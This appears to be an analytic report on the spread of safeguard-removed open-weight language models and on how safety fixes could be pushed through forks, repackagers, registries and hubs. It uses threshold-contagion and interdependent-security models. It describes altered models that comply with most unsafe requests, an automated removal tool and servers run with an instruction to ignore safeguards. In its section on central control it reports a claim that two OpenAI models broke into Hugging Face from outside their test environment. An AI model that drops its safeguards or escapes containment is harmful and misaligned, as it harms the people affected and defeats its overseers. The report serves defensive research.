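| Study | Data up to | How it identified altered models | Models counted | Repackaged or quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Descriptions, and links to known altered models and datasets | 11,598 | 75% |
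| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 | 48% |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords, then a language model | 12,182 | 67% |

All three totals are rough. Keyword searches miss altered models with innocuous names and pick up unaltered ones that merely mention the subject. 10a Labs did not have anyone check the language model's decisions or measure how often they were wrong. Lin and colleagues tried similar methods on 2,436 labelled models, half of them altered. Keywords alone classified 74 per cent correctly, and a language model that read the descriptions classified 85 per cent correctly. 10a Labs combined the two approaches and used a newer language model, so its results may be more accurate.

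Lin and colleagues' own method was right on 99 per cent of the same models, but their definition is broader. It covers models that never had safeguards, including the most downloaded one in their data, so their total is not a count of safety removals.

The uploaders' labels do seem to reflect a real difference in behaviour. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80 per cent of them on average, and the unaltered ones with 19 per cent.

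### Many producers and a few repackagers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had produced original altered models, and 61 per cent of them had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had repackaged altered models. The two groups were mostly separate, since only 24 per cent of producers also repackaged models.

The originals averaged 2.4 repackaged copies each, but one producer's 192 models accounted for roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Everyone else's models averaged just under two.

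Three repackagers made 52 per cent of the copies, and the largest made 36 per cent. Its operators take public requests for models to convert and have automated part of the work. The owner of the third-largest account claims to belong to the same team, so two groups may be behind all three accounts. Altered models are a small part of that account's output of more than 26,000 models. The repackagers took what producers had made public, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinated with the producers.

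Downloads are even more concentrated. The models in Sokhansanj's data had about 43 million tracked downloads by September 2025. The top five accounts received 61 per cent of these and the top 20 received 86 per cent, although those 20 hosted only 54 per cent of the repositories. (The paper's abstract refers to the top 5 per cent of accounts, but the results are for the top five.)

Sokhansanj also reports that quantized copies received only 10 per cent of downloads, which would make repackagers much less important than their number of uploads suggests. But this seems inconsistent with his finding that the largest repackager alone received 21.5 per cent. He inferred quantization from names and tags and left out a third of the repositories because the information was missing or unclear, so he probably missed many popular quantized files.

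Evidence about running copies is scarcer. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day scan of the internet that found 175,108 computers running local models and accepting connections from strangers. Of the precision levels observed, 72 per cent were 4-bit and 19 per cent were 16-bit, which suggests that most model files in use are quantized, at least on computers left open in this way. At least 201 of the computers, about one in 900, ran their models with a standard instruction to ignore safeguards. That figure does not measure how many models had altered weights, so the number of altered models running remains unknown.

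### Growth before and after automation

Removing a model's safeguards took some technical knowledge until a new tool automated the work in November 2025. In the 22 months before the tool's release, producers published about 89 original altered models a month, according to 10a Labs. In the four and a half months after the release, they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

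The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, or about 180 a month at the average rate. That leaves about 155 a month, well above the earlier total of 89. Some of the 155 may also have come from the tool, because a fifth of the originals in the data have no information about how they were made.

Growth had been uneven before the tool appeared. Sokhansanj found that it was fastest in the second half of 2024 and had slowed by the summer of 2025, and he attributed the slowdown to fewer notable new models for people to alter. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with one of three tags for removed safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could…*). This count is lower than 10a Labs' total, but it comes from a much narrower search, so it is not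 evidence of a decline.

10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before automation increased the supply of models. The acceleration coincided with the growth of a registry that lets users install a model with a single command. Instructions for 43 per cent of the projects mention the registry, while those for 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the projects use one family of altered models, mainly because the registry offers it by default.

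10a Labs concluded that applications depend more on how easily developers can install a model than on how many models exist. The timing supports this, but people were building more AI software of every kind in 2025. A count of similar projects that use unaltered models would show how much of the rise in applications was part of that general growth.

### What people use altered models for

Defenders of altered models object to treating them all as tools for crime. Stokel-Walker quotes the developer of one removal tool, who argues that it merely makes a model answer whatever people ask. The developer also attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, thinks free distribution creates obvious risks but accepts that security professionals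 can use these models to investigate vulnerabilities. An ordinary model may refuse such work because the request looks like an attack.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, replies that the benefits do not outweigh the risks, since nobody controls a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants something in between, where people could customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

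Two studies give different estimates of how many of the GitHub projects are malicious. 10a Labs classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues examined a smaller set of 229 projects and judged most benign and 14 malicious. The studies used different definitions of malicious use, and neither had data on what people did with the software after installing it.

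### Why removal is easier than repair

Suppose someone publishes an altered version of the chat model from the earlier example on the same day the developer publishes a corrected one. Both are new files in new repositories, and neither changes any existing copy. A repackager could convert either within hours, so at this stage the fix can spread as easily as the alteration.

After that, the altered version can spread without further action from people who are content with the model they have. A person who wants a model without refusals searches for one, downloads it and starts using it. Existing forks don't have to change, and it makes no difference how many of their maintainers disapprove.

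The corrected version does little good until it replaces the faulty copies, which still work. It reaches the paralegal only if the legal-software company, the repackager and the law firm's IT department all act. She will probably never look for a replacement herself, because the copy on her laptop answers her questions well.

If each of 1,000 maintainers independently has a 1 per cent chance of publishing a version with its safeguards removed, at least one almost certainly will, and one is enough to make it available to everyone. If each has a 1 per cent chance of adopting a safety fix, about 990 of the 1,000 forks will remain without it.

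Safety removal therefore looks so successful partly because people judge it by availability. It has not spread far when measured by share of models and downloads, which matter more for a fix. The 8,608 repositories that Sokhansanj found were about 0.4 per cent of the models on Hugging Face at the time, a share that a developer would consider a failure for a safety fix. Their combined tracked downloads only slightly exceeded the 38.4 million of one popular unaltered model.

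### One exposure or several

The spread of safety-removal edits mostly resembles simple contagion, in which a single exposure is enough for someone to adopt a behavior. A producer can alter a model without waiting for anyone else and gains nothing from matching what other producers do. A repackager needs only a public file and perhaps one request. Automation reduced the work involved, and output jumped within a month.

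The jump does not rule out thresholds. In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold depends partly on how risky or difficult it is to join in, so a tool that reduces the work could lower many thresholds at once and start a cascade. Producers might also worry about losing their accounts or reputations and, like rioters, feel safer once others have gone first. But hundreds of people may instead have read about the tool and tried it independently, without any contagion.

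The comparison suggested earlier for safetensors conversions could help separate these explanations. For each account, a researcher would count how many of its past comment partners had already published an altered model. In a simple contagion, later contacts should add no more to the chance of publishing than the first did. If people need reinforcement, the second or third should add much more.

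The largest repackager's request page, which has about 3,000 public discussions, would allow a more direct test of whether reinforcement matters. If the repackager typically converts a model after one request, reinforcement plays little part at that step. If it waits until several people have asked, it has something like a threshold.

Users may need more reassurance than producers do. Sokhansanj suggests that users prefer accounts with established reputations, which would help explain why 20 accounts receive most of the downloads. If so, a person could decide to try an altered model without any encouragement but still check what others had downloaded before choosing whose copy to trust.

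### When a large repackager's account disappeared

The second-largest repackager in 10a Labs' data had published 936 copies, or 11 per cent of the total. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. The company reports that copies of the models remain available elsewhere, and argues from this case that taking down producers does not meaningfully reduce availability.

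The case only weakly supports that claim. 10a Labs does not report how many of the 936 models were still available in a similar format afterwards. Because copies are so unevenly distributed, this account may have held the only quantized version of some models, in which case people with ordinary computers would have lost access until someone converted the original again. The account also belonged to a repackager, so the producers' originals remained available when it disappeared, and the case provides little evidence about what happens when an original is removed. 10a Labs does not explain who removed the models or why. The response may depend on whether the owner left voluntarily or was expelled by the hub, since supporters might rush to re-upload an expelled owner's files.

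In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed one altered model that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks. Other altered models from the same creator stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that one and not others. Removing a single model while leaving close substitutes online is also a weak test of removal's effects.

Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs for the 11,598 models in their data and found 3,826 of them (33 per cent) under the same author and model name. Those copies would remain if Hugging Face deleted its own. Removal could make some of the other models harder to find, but the search would have missed renamed copies and any that people had saved on their own computers.

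## Why maintainers do not share one threshold

Some maintainers wait to see what others do before adopting a fix, while automated converters and people who have abandoned their forks take no notice of their peers. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, use a formula that separates these cases:

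threshold = R / γ

R, a person's resistance, is how much she would prefer to keep things as they are if other people's choices did not matter to her. γ is the extra value adopting would have for her if all her contacts had adopted.

Suppose a maintainer's resistance to re-basing, R, is 6 points and γ is 20. Her threshold is 6/20, or 30 per cent of her contacts. A tool that halved her resistance would lower the threshold to 15 per cent. Her contacts affect her decision only when R is between 0 and 20. She adopts the fix as soon as she hears of it if R is below zero, and never adopts it if R is above 20, because even if all her contacts adopted it, that would not make up for the work.

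Tanase and colleagues estimated R and γ by asking 300 people to choose between imaginary messaging apps and 296 people to choose between energy policies. They told participants what share of their peers had picked each option. Peers could change the decision in 61 per cent of cases for the apps and 20 per cent for the policies. Safety fixes may be closer to the policies, because a corrected model, unlike a messaging app, is useful regardless of who else has it. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with model maintainers.

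### Who has to act

Automated converters respond only to the parent's developer, and this group may be large. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that much of the model reuse on Hugging Face consists of converting parent models into smaller formats, such as 4-bit and 8-bit versions. But a script that converts new releases may not replace old files, and people rarely update quantized copies in place.

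Active fine-tuners fit the theory best, because they want to know whether a fix works and can learn this from other people's experience. Their thresholds also depend on the fix. *Heirloom* (2026) compares two kinds of upgrade to Qwen models. An adapter trained on Qwen3-4B still loads on a later refresh with the same architecture. Moving it to Qwen3.5 is much harder, because that model replaces three of every four attention layers with a different type and has a vocabulary 63 per cent larger. The same person might adopt a corrected Qwen3 within a day but refuse a fix that came only with Qwen3.5. The model's age may also matter, since earlier research summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found that changes to weights become less common later in a model's life, relative to changes to documentation and settings.

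Companies with customers have more to lose from a bad update. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes how, when a new foundation model comes out, they can either pay again for capabilities they have already built or stay on the old model and miss the improvements. Customers and testing costs probably influence this choice more than other forks do, although a rival's successful move could reassure a hesitant manager.

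The way a developer publishes a fix can determine whether a company has to decide to adopt it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) reports that only 12 per cent of software projects specify which revision of a model they use. The others get whatever files are currently under the model's name, so if the developer overwrites the faulty files, they can receive the fix without anyone choosing it. If the fix goes into a new repository, somebody has to change the name in the code. That may take a while, since the same study found that projects mainly change models to gain new capabilities. Projects may also struggle to find the new version. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 57 per cent of 330 major versions had no predecessor or successor among the same owner's repositories.

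Maintainers of merged models depend more on the parent models than on what other maintainers do, though no study seems to have measured how they decide. If a safety fix leaves the architecture unchanged, they can swap in fixed parents one at a time. If the fix comes only with a new architecture, they have to wait until every parent has adopted it, because they cannot average the new weights with the old ones. Their threshold is then 100 per cent of the two or three parents, however many other models in the family have adopted the fix.

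People who have abandoned a repository never adopt, but outsiders cannot easily tell them from owners who have doubts.

Opponents of a fix never adopt it, and they may also affect other maintainers' decisions. Harris and Topaz allow for peers who discourage a behaviour as well as peers who encourage it. If a maintainer would normally adopt a fix after three peers have, but a respected critic cancels out one of them, she needs a fourth.

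### A family of 100 models

In a hypothetical family of 100 derived models, every maintainer can see how many models have a fix. Twenty models get it automatically once the developer fixes the parent model. Another thirty have active maintainers. Ten of these maintainers adopt the fix when 15 per cent of the family has it, ten at 25 per cent and ten at 45 per cent. The other fifty models never adopt it.

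When the developer corrects the parent, uptake among derived models goes straight to 20 per cent. The maintainers with a threshold of 15 per cent then adopt the fix, raising uptake to 30 per cent, and those with a threshold of 25 per cent raise it to 40. Uptake stops there because the remaining ten have a threshold of 45 per cent.

If the developer persuades five of those last ten to adopt at the start, uptake begins at 25 per cent. Everyone with a threshold of 15 or 25 per cent then adopts, which raises uptake to 45 per cent. The other five of the ten adopt next, and uptake ends at 50 per cent.

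An analyst who knew only the average might give all thirty active maintainers a threshold of 28.3 per cent. The table compares final uptake under that shared threshold with final uptake when thresholds differ. In the middle column, all seeds come from the 45 per cent group.

| Seeds | Final uptake with the actual thresholds | Final uptake if everyone has the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
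| Four | 44% | 24% |
| Five | 50% | 25% |
| Nine | 50% | 50% |

Giving every maintainer the average threshold halves the predicted uptake without seeds and also gives the wrong effect for seeding. Under that assumption, five seeds would convert only themselves and nine would add thirty models, when either number would really add ten.

Choosing different seeds would waste the effort. The maintainers with a threshold of 15 per cent are probably the easiest to persuade, but they would adopt anyway, so if five of them were seeded, uptake would still stop at 40 per cent, only one round sooner.

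Persuading active maintainers cannot raise uptake above 50 per cent, because fifty of the models never change. Someone else would have to change those forks for uptake to go higher. If the hub replaced the files in five abandoned repositories, uptake would start at 25 per cent, climb to 45 and end at 55. The outcome also depends heavily on the number of automatic conversions. With 14 instead of 20, uptake would start at 14 per cent and stay there.

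In the simulations by Almirall and colleagues, making one firm in twenty much more receptive, without changing the average threshold, raised the share of runs with a cascade from 20 to 86 per cent. But when the researchers compared larger changes of equal total size, lowering every firm's threshold a little produced a cascade in every run, compared with 74 per cent of runs with a receptive minority. A developer may therefore gain more by making a fix easier for everyone to adopt than by looking for early adopters.

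### When popular forks are harder to persuade

Thresholds in the 100-model family don't depend on popularity, but in practice they might. If a fix goes wrong, it affects more users of a popular fork, so the fork's maintainer may want to see more successes before adopting it.

A popular fork might have 20 small neighbours. Each small fork's maintainer watches the popular fork and three forks outside the group, and adopts the fix once any of those four has. If the popular fork's maintainer also needs only one adopter, the fix can spread from any of the 21 forks to the whole group. If that maintainer waits for ten, one small seed converts no other fork in the group, and the developer has to persuade the maintainers of either ten small forks or the popular one. The choice of seed therefore matters more when the maintainers of popular forks are cautious.

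It is unclear whether percentage thresholds rise with the number of ties. Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016), in *Local cascades induced global contagion*, studied people who bought credit on the internet calling service Skype. The share of a buyer's contacts who had bought credit first did not depend on how many contacts the buyer had. Even so, at the same percentage threshold, someone with 50 contacts needs five times as many adopters among them as someone with ten.

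In other models, the best-connected agents act first. In the security game of *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection* (2015), only agents with at least a certain number of ties invest in protection, presumably because they are more exposed. This pattern would help a fix spread. When Almirall and colleagues gave the lowest thresholds to firms at hubs and bridges, every run produced a cascade, compared with 51 per cent of runs when they placed the low-threshold firms at random.

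Popular seeds may also cost more to recruit. Tanase and colleagues simulated this case using their participants' estimated thresholds, and most rules based only on network position did worse than picking seeds at random. The best rule selected less-connected people who could still spread a behaviour that needs reinforcement, but it worked well only when the planner had estimates of individual thresholds. A version that assumed equal thresholds did no better than random choice when there were few seeds.

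### When one party's protection depends on another's

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses the example of airline baggage to show that a threshold can arise from costs and risks alone. An airline that screens the bags it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. In 1988, a bomb in a bag that had started its journey in Malta destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie.

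In their example with two airlines, an explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20 per cent chance of losing its own plane to a bomb it loads, and a 10 per cent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200 and is worth the cost. If the other does not, a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway in a tenth of the cases, so screening saves only 180 and is not worth the cost. Each airline therefore does best to copy the other, although the expected cost to each is 185 if both screen and 280 if neither does.

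For a larger group, Kunreuther and Heal's model implies that an airline should screen if

c < pL(1 − q/(n − 1))ᵘ

where c is the cost of screening, p is the chance of losing a plane to a bomb it loads itself, L is the loss, q is the chance that an unscreened airline passes on a bomb, n is the number of airlines and u is the number of others that do not screen. The part in brackets, raised to the power u, is the chance that none of them passes a bomb to this airline. With ten airlines and the same risks as before, the formula gives these thresholds:

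| Cost of screening | How many of the other nine must screen first |
|---|---|
| 180 | None |
| 182 | 1 |
| 185 | 3 |
| 190 | 5 |
| 195 | 7 |
| Over 200 | The airline never screens |

Costs differ by little more than a tenth between an airline that goes first and one that never follows. The work needed to apply a safety fix varies far more, from minutes to days.

Some fixes for AI models protect people in this interdependent way. On a company network, malicious code in one model file can spread from the computer that loads it to others, so one team gains less from converting its files to safetensors if other teams still load pickle files. Kunreuther and Heal found that the problem is worse for computers than for airlines, because a bomb destroys one plane while a virus can infect every machine. As the number of unprotected computers on a network grows, the benefit of protecting one of them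 falls towards zero.

Vaccination has the opposite effect. If a disease spreads only between people and everyone else has had a fully effective vaccine, the last person gains nothing from getting vaccinated. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) found situations in which the incentive to invest in security falls as more people invest. Attackers might stop trying a jailbreak once most forks resist it, which would leave the remaining maintainers with less reason to adopt the fix. Publicising high uptake could then discourage them from adopting it. Stronger refusals may fit neither pattern, because they mostly protect people other than the maintainer, whose own benefit may be small whatever everyone else does.

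Where there is a threshold, a planner may need to persuade only a few parties. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) proved in *Modeling interdependent risks* that the smallest group that can tip everybody else into investing is also the cheapest. The same holds for seeding active maintainers in the 100-model family, because any group that brings uptake to 50 per cent must include five from the 45 per cent group, and adding others only raises the cost.

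### When maintainers can switch back

Adoption is permanent in most threshold models, but suppose each maintainer in the 100-model family removes the fix when the share of other models with it falls below their own threshold.

Uptake has reached 50 per cent with the help of the five seeds. Five maintainers from the 15 per cent group then switch to a version without refusals because it attracts more downloads, and uptake falls to 45 per cent. Each maintainer with a threshold of 45 sees only 44 other adopters and drops the fix, which lowers uptake to 35 per cent. If the five who left come back, uptake recovers only to 40 per cent. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) describes this kind of dependence on history, in which a behaviour retreats along a different path from the one it spread along.

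The same rule can also make a temporary payment effective. If the developer paid the five seeds only until uptake reached 50 per cent, the seeds would keep the fix afterwards because 49 other models would have it. If the developer paid only four seeds, only 43 other models would have the fix, and the seeds would drop it when the payments stopped.

Maintainers may not drop a fix when others do. A maintainer who waited to see whether the fix worked for others still knows the answer after they drop it. Switching back is more plausible if the fix lowers a fork's downloads or ranking.

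Theories of competing contagions describe what happens when two options spread at once. *Competitive Contagion in Networks* (2011) divides the decision into whether to adopt anything and which option to choose. If a is the share of a person's neighbours with the first option and b the share with the second, one version of the model gives the chance that she adopts the first as

(a + b)ʳ / (1 + (b/a)ˢ)

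where r controls how neighbours affect the decision to adopt at all, and s controls how strongly she favours the more common option. Suppose that three of a maintainer's ten neighbours have a safety fix and one has a safety-removal edit. If r and s are both 1, she has a 30 per cent chance of adopting the fix and a 10 per cent chance of adopting the edit. If s is 2, the chances are 36 and 4 per cent.

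Oddly, this implies that a neighbour who removes refusals makes a safety fix more likely to spread. With s at 2, the chance of adopting the fix would be only 30 per cent if the neighbour with the edit had left her model alone. That effect could make sense for phones, where any purchase suggests that phones are useful, but it makes little sense for two changes with opposite aims. Separating the two decisions is still useful, because many maintainers never consider changing their forks.

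Competition can end with one technology dominant, but differences between people and the ability to switch can let rivals coexist, according to *Competition, Switching, and Control in Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics* (2026). Coexistence seems more likely than dominance among derived open-weight models, because people who want refusals and people who want none can each keep their own copies. Most producers of altered models also publish a single new model without changing anyone else's fork.

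A developer could also seed a fix to keep an edit from spreading. *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model* (2011) proved that blocking seeds have diminishing returns, so picking them greedily works reasonably well. But blocking could at most change which version people get when they are not looking for an altered one.

### Estimating thresholds from data

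The simplest way to estimate a person's threshold is to count how many of their contacts adopted first. Karsai and colleagues did this for Skype credit over 89 months, in a network of about 510 million registered users. On average, 19 per cent of a buyer's contacts had already bought credit, but the figure varied widely.

Fewer than 6 per cent of active users had bought credit after seven years. To reproduce the largest connected group of buyers in a simulation, Karsai and colleagues had to assume that 73 per cent of users would never buy any. When these non-buyers made up less than about 60 per cent of the simulated network, adoption spread rapidly through everyone else. Between 60 and 80 per cent it slowed, and at around 90 per cent it broke into isolated pockets.

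Tanase and colleagues explain two ways that adoption records can mislead. If someone has not adopted, the record cannot show whether she is waiting for more people to adopt or would never adopt. If she has adopted, she may have reached her threshold long before she acted. A maintainer with a threshold of 15 per cent who checks for updates every three months might not adopt until uptake is 40 per cent, and her threshold would then look like 40 per cent in the record.

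A single snapshot of a network can narrow the range of possible thresholds. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) starts by assuming that everyone has the same threshold. That threshold must be higher than the largest share of adopting neighbours around any non-adopter, and no higher than the smallest share around any adopter. If those shares are 35 and 40 per cent, the threshold is above 35 per cent and at most 40. Some people decide independently, so in practice the best estimate is the value that separates most adopters from most non-adopters. An analyst could apply this method to fine-tuners and companies separately, to avoid averaging over people who decide differently.

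*Heterogeneous Peer Effects in the Linear Threshold Model* (Tran and Zheleva, 2022) estimates a threshold for each person, using methods designed to separate cause from correlation. In tests on artificial and real data, these estimates improved predictions of who would adopt over time.

Choice experiments need no adoption records. A researcher could show maintainers hypothetical fixes that differ in hours of work required, effect on test scores and the share of similar forks that have already adopted them, then ask which they would install. Maintainers may overstate their diligence, but the experiment would at least include those who have never adopted a fix.

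### When a shared cause looks like peer influence

Suppose 100 maintainers all ignore one another. One Monday, an update fixes a conversion tool that used to crash. Thirty maintainers check the tool daily and convert their models right away. Another thirty check weekly and convert later that week, and the remaining forty check monthly and convert after that.

An analyst who counted earlier adopters would find a wide spread of thresholds. The weekly checkers would all appear to need at least 30 per cent of the group to adopt first, and the monthly checkers at least 60 per cent. The analyst might then advise a developer to pay thirty maintainers to adopt the next fix early, but this would not persuade anyone else to adopt it.

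The one-day burst of safetensors conversions in March 2024 may be an example. Casey and colleagues tentatively link it to a repair of the tool. Karsai and colleagues partly guard against the problem by ignoring ties between people who adopted at the same time. This would deal with a one-day burst, but maintainers who check weekly or monthly would still look as if they had followed someone.

A randomised trial would be more reliable. A developer could pick half the active forks at random and offer their maintainers help with a fix a month before everyone else. Researchers would then compare maintainers who had not yet received the offer and who watch the same number of forks. A tool update would reach these maintainers regardless of how many of the forks they watch had received help. If those who watch more of the helped forks adopted the fix more often during that month, peer influence would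 be the most likely explanation.

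## Which points in the model supply chain are worth targeting

When a popular repackager rebuilds its files from a corrected parent model, everyone who later downloads from that account gets the fix, whether or not they have heard of it. This makes the repackager a control point. It is also a seed if other maintainers notice the change, conclude that the fix is safe and adopt it themselves.

A planner can estimate the effect of a control point from download counts before the fix exists. The effect of a seed is harder to estimate because it depends on maintainers' thresholds and on which other maintainers they watch, and nobody has measured either for model maintainers. Control points also work when maintainers ignore one another. Package registries used control points when they made two-factor login compulsory, while the plan to secure Internet routing through a few large carriers relied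 on seeds.

An effective control point can be a poor seed if it doesn't persuade other maintainers to adopt the fix. For example, a repackager whose scripts replace files without comment could correct thousands of downloads without persuading anyone. A fine-tuner with few users might persuade many maintainers by publishing careful before-and-after tests, even though it would correct almost no downloads directly.

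### Who can change what people receive

| Candidate | What one change can do | Reason to act | Reason to hold back | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Replace the files under the old name | Reputation | Other people's products may break | Use an older revision or someone else's copy |
| Repackager | Replace the quantized files that laptop users download | Users value quick, reliable conversions | Unpaid work | Use another repackager or convert the model themselves |
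| Local registry | Change which file a model's short name leads to | Fewer faulty models in its library | Complaints about changed behaviour | Ask for an exact version or import a file |
| Hosting company | Swap the weights for every customer at once | Pressure from business customers | Customers have tuned products to the old version | Switch host or run the model themselves |
| Maker of training or inference software | Change the default parent, loader or filter | Reputation for security | Older models may stop working | Change the setting or keep the old software |
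| Model hub | Show warnings, change search results, block files | Trust in the hub | Uploaders may leave | Use another hub or a saved copy |

The incentives in the table are informed guesses, because no researchers seem to have asked these groups how they would respond to a safety fix. The data on reach are better, but the results depend heavily on how researchers count downloads.

In Chen and colleagues' snapshot, models with at least one child received 82 per cent of downloads, while derived models received 15 per cent. Models in the first third of a chain averaged 469,382 downloads, compared with 1,029 for those in the last third. Based on these figures, the original developer's page appears to be by far the strongest control point.

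But many of those downloads are automatic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites vLLM, a program for running models, whose routine tests download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. When the study counted each user once a day and included only models less than a year old, three repackaging groups together accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads.

Developers still have a great deal of reach. Qwen's models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 46 per cent of the total for the language models that Lambert and Brand tracked. A fix will reach much of that audience only if the developer overwrites the old files instead of opening a new repository, but overwriting changes the model without warning for businesses that rely on its old behaviour.

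The evidence that registries influence which models people use comes from altered models. Of the projects that 10a Labs found, 499 use the family that the Ollama registry offers by default, while only 109 use models from the producer with about 1,800 repackaged copies. The default family's creator is also prolific, so the registry may not explain the whole gap. Making a corrected model the default should also increase its use, though nobody has measured this.

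Hosting companies can correct running copies directly. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, gives some indication of which models their customers use. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models handled 58 per cent of the traffic to OpenRouter's ten most used open models in January 2026. Meta's share of the monthly top-ten traffic had fallen from 37 per cent to zero in a year. Users of hosted models evidently switch quickly, so a fix for an old model may protect few of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cautions that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users.

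Software makers control the settings around a model's weights, though rarely the weights themselves. Laufer and colleagues found automatically generated model cards for 30 per cent of derived models, which gives a rough idea of how many new forks a change to training software could affect. PyTorch's restricted loader shows that software changes can have similar reach among people who run models.

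The hub can change which models nearly everyone sees. In May 2026, Hugging Face (2026) added a "Base only" switch that hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized copy from its list of models. Although this switch is unrelated to safety, a similar one could hide forks of a parent with a known flaw. It would miss forks with no parent listed, and it would give uploaders a reason not to list one.

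### A fix in 70 per cent of downloads

In a hypothetical case, 10 per cent of new downloads of a model family come from the developer, 60 per cent from three repackagers and 30 per cent from elsewhere. If only the developer publishes corrected files, 10 per cent of new downloads include the fix. If the three repackagers also rebuild their files with the fix, the share rises to 70 per cent.

Running copies change much more slowly. Suppose each user has one copy, anyone who downloads again returns to the same source, and there are no new users. Uptake among running copies is then the share of users who download again multiplied by the share of downloads with the fix.

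| Users who download again | Running copies fixed, developer alone | Running copies fixed, developer and repackagers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 14% |
| 40% | 4% | 28% |
| 60% | 6% | 42% |
| 100% | 10% | 70% |

Updating the files and persuading users to download them again multiply each other's effects. Persuading another 10 per cent of users to download again raises uptake of the fix by one percentage point if only the developer has acted, but by seven if the repackagers have too. Reminding people to update their models would therefore achieve far more once the popular files contain the fix.

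In this case, even a complete cascade would add only half as much as the three repackagers do by changing their own files. With 20 per cent of users downloading again, the repackagers' files account for 12 of the 14 points. If their example then persuaded every other source to adopt the fix, the remaining 30 per cent of downloads would add six points.

A 60 per cent share for three repackagers is well above the 22 per cent measured for recent models of all kinds. At 22 per cent, the fix would reach 32 per cent of new downloads and about 6 per cent of running copies. The split probably differs a lot between families, and there seems to be no published breakdown. A developer can estimate the split for one family from the hub's download counts if most repackagers have named the parent model.

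### Objections to relying on repackagers

The argument for starting with repackagers is mainly practical. They are few, easy to find and used to converting new releases quickly, and they can make a quantized copy without retraining anything. A developer could give them corrected files before announcing a flaw, so that the fix is ready in popular formats on the day of the announcement.

One objection is that people who dislike a corrected model can get the old one elsewhere. If a quarter of the repackagers' users did this in the invented case, the fix would reach 55 per cent of new downloads instead of 70. Altered models stay available in much the same way.

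But people looking for an altered model want something that the ordinary version won't do. Most users of a faulty model have no such reason to look for the old file, especially if the new one works just as well. Substitution is a bigger concern when a fix slows the model down or makes it refuse harmless requests.

Repackagers are also often volunteers or very small groups. The five largest repackagers of altered models in 10a Labs' data include a student developer and a three-person conversion service. If a developer or regulator expected such people to test every fix, meet deadlines and answer complaints, some might stop converting models. Their users would then lose a source for all the other models they convert, too.

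The developer could do most of this work instead by publishing quantized files and test results for repackagers to copy. An automated pipeline that rebuilds and uploads files whenever the parent model changes would also help. These pipelines have been easier to set up since June 2026, when Hugging Face began letting people publish from automated build systems without storing a secret access key in them.

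The objection about central control is harder to answer. If three accounts can correct most people's models, those accounts can also damage the models by mistake, under pressure or after a break-in. Hubs are vulnerable too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, says OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from outside their test environment. A hub able to replace weights on everyone's computers would be a far more valuable target. Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face raises a different concern, that one company with its own commercial interests would hold that power.

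Chen and colleagues advise developers to keep local mirrors of critical parent models, where the licence allows, in case someone deletes the originals. This is sensible, but every mirror is another copy that somebody has to correct.

Asking repackagers to help therefore seems reasonable if the developer does most of the work and the old files remain available under a clear warning. Keeping the old files somewhat reduces uptake of the fix, but it lets users go back if the fix is faulty and lets researchers compare the two versions.

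### Notices and pull requests

The best evidence about notices comes from Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014 in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. The flaw let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Three weeks later, researchers scanned the Internet for servers that were still vulnerable and looked up their operators' email contacts. They randomly split the contacts into two groups and emailed one on 28 April and the other on 7 May.

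Within a day of the first emails, 20.6 per cent of the first group had begun patching, compared with 10.8 per cent of the second group, which had not yet been emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5 and 26.8 per cent. The second group caught up after receiving its own emails, and both groups levelled off at around 57 per cent. Because the groups were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that a direct notice speeds up repairs, but an operator counted as having begun after patching a single server.

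A small survey of operators suggests that the emails worked because they listed particular machines. All 17 operators who answered already knew about Heartbleed and had done something about it. When the researchers asked why some servers were still vulnerable, the most common answers were that the operators did not control those servers directly or that their own scans had missed them. A notice to fork maintainers might similarly work better if it named the affected files and included a test for the flaw.

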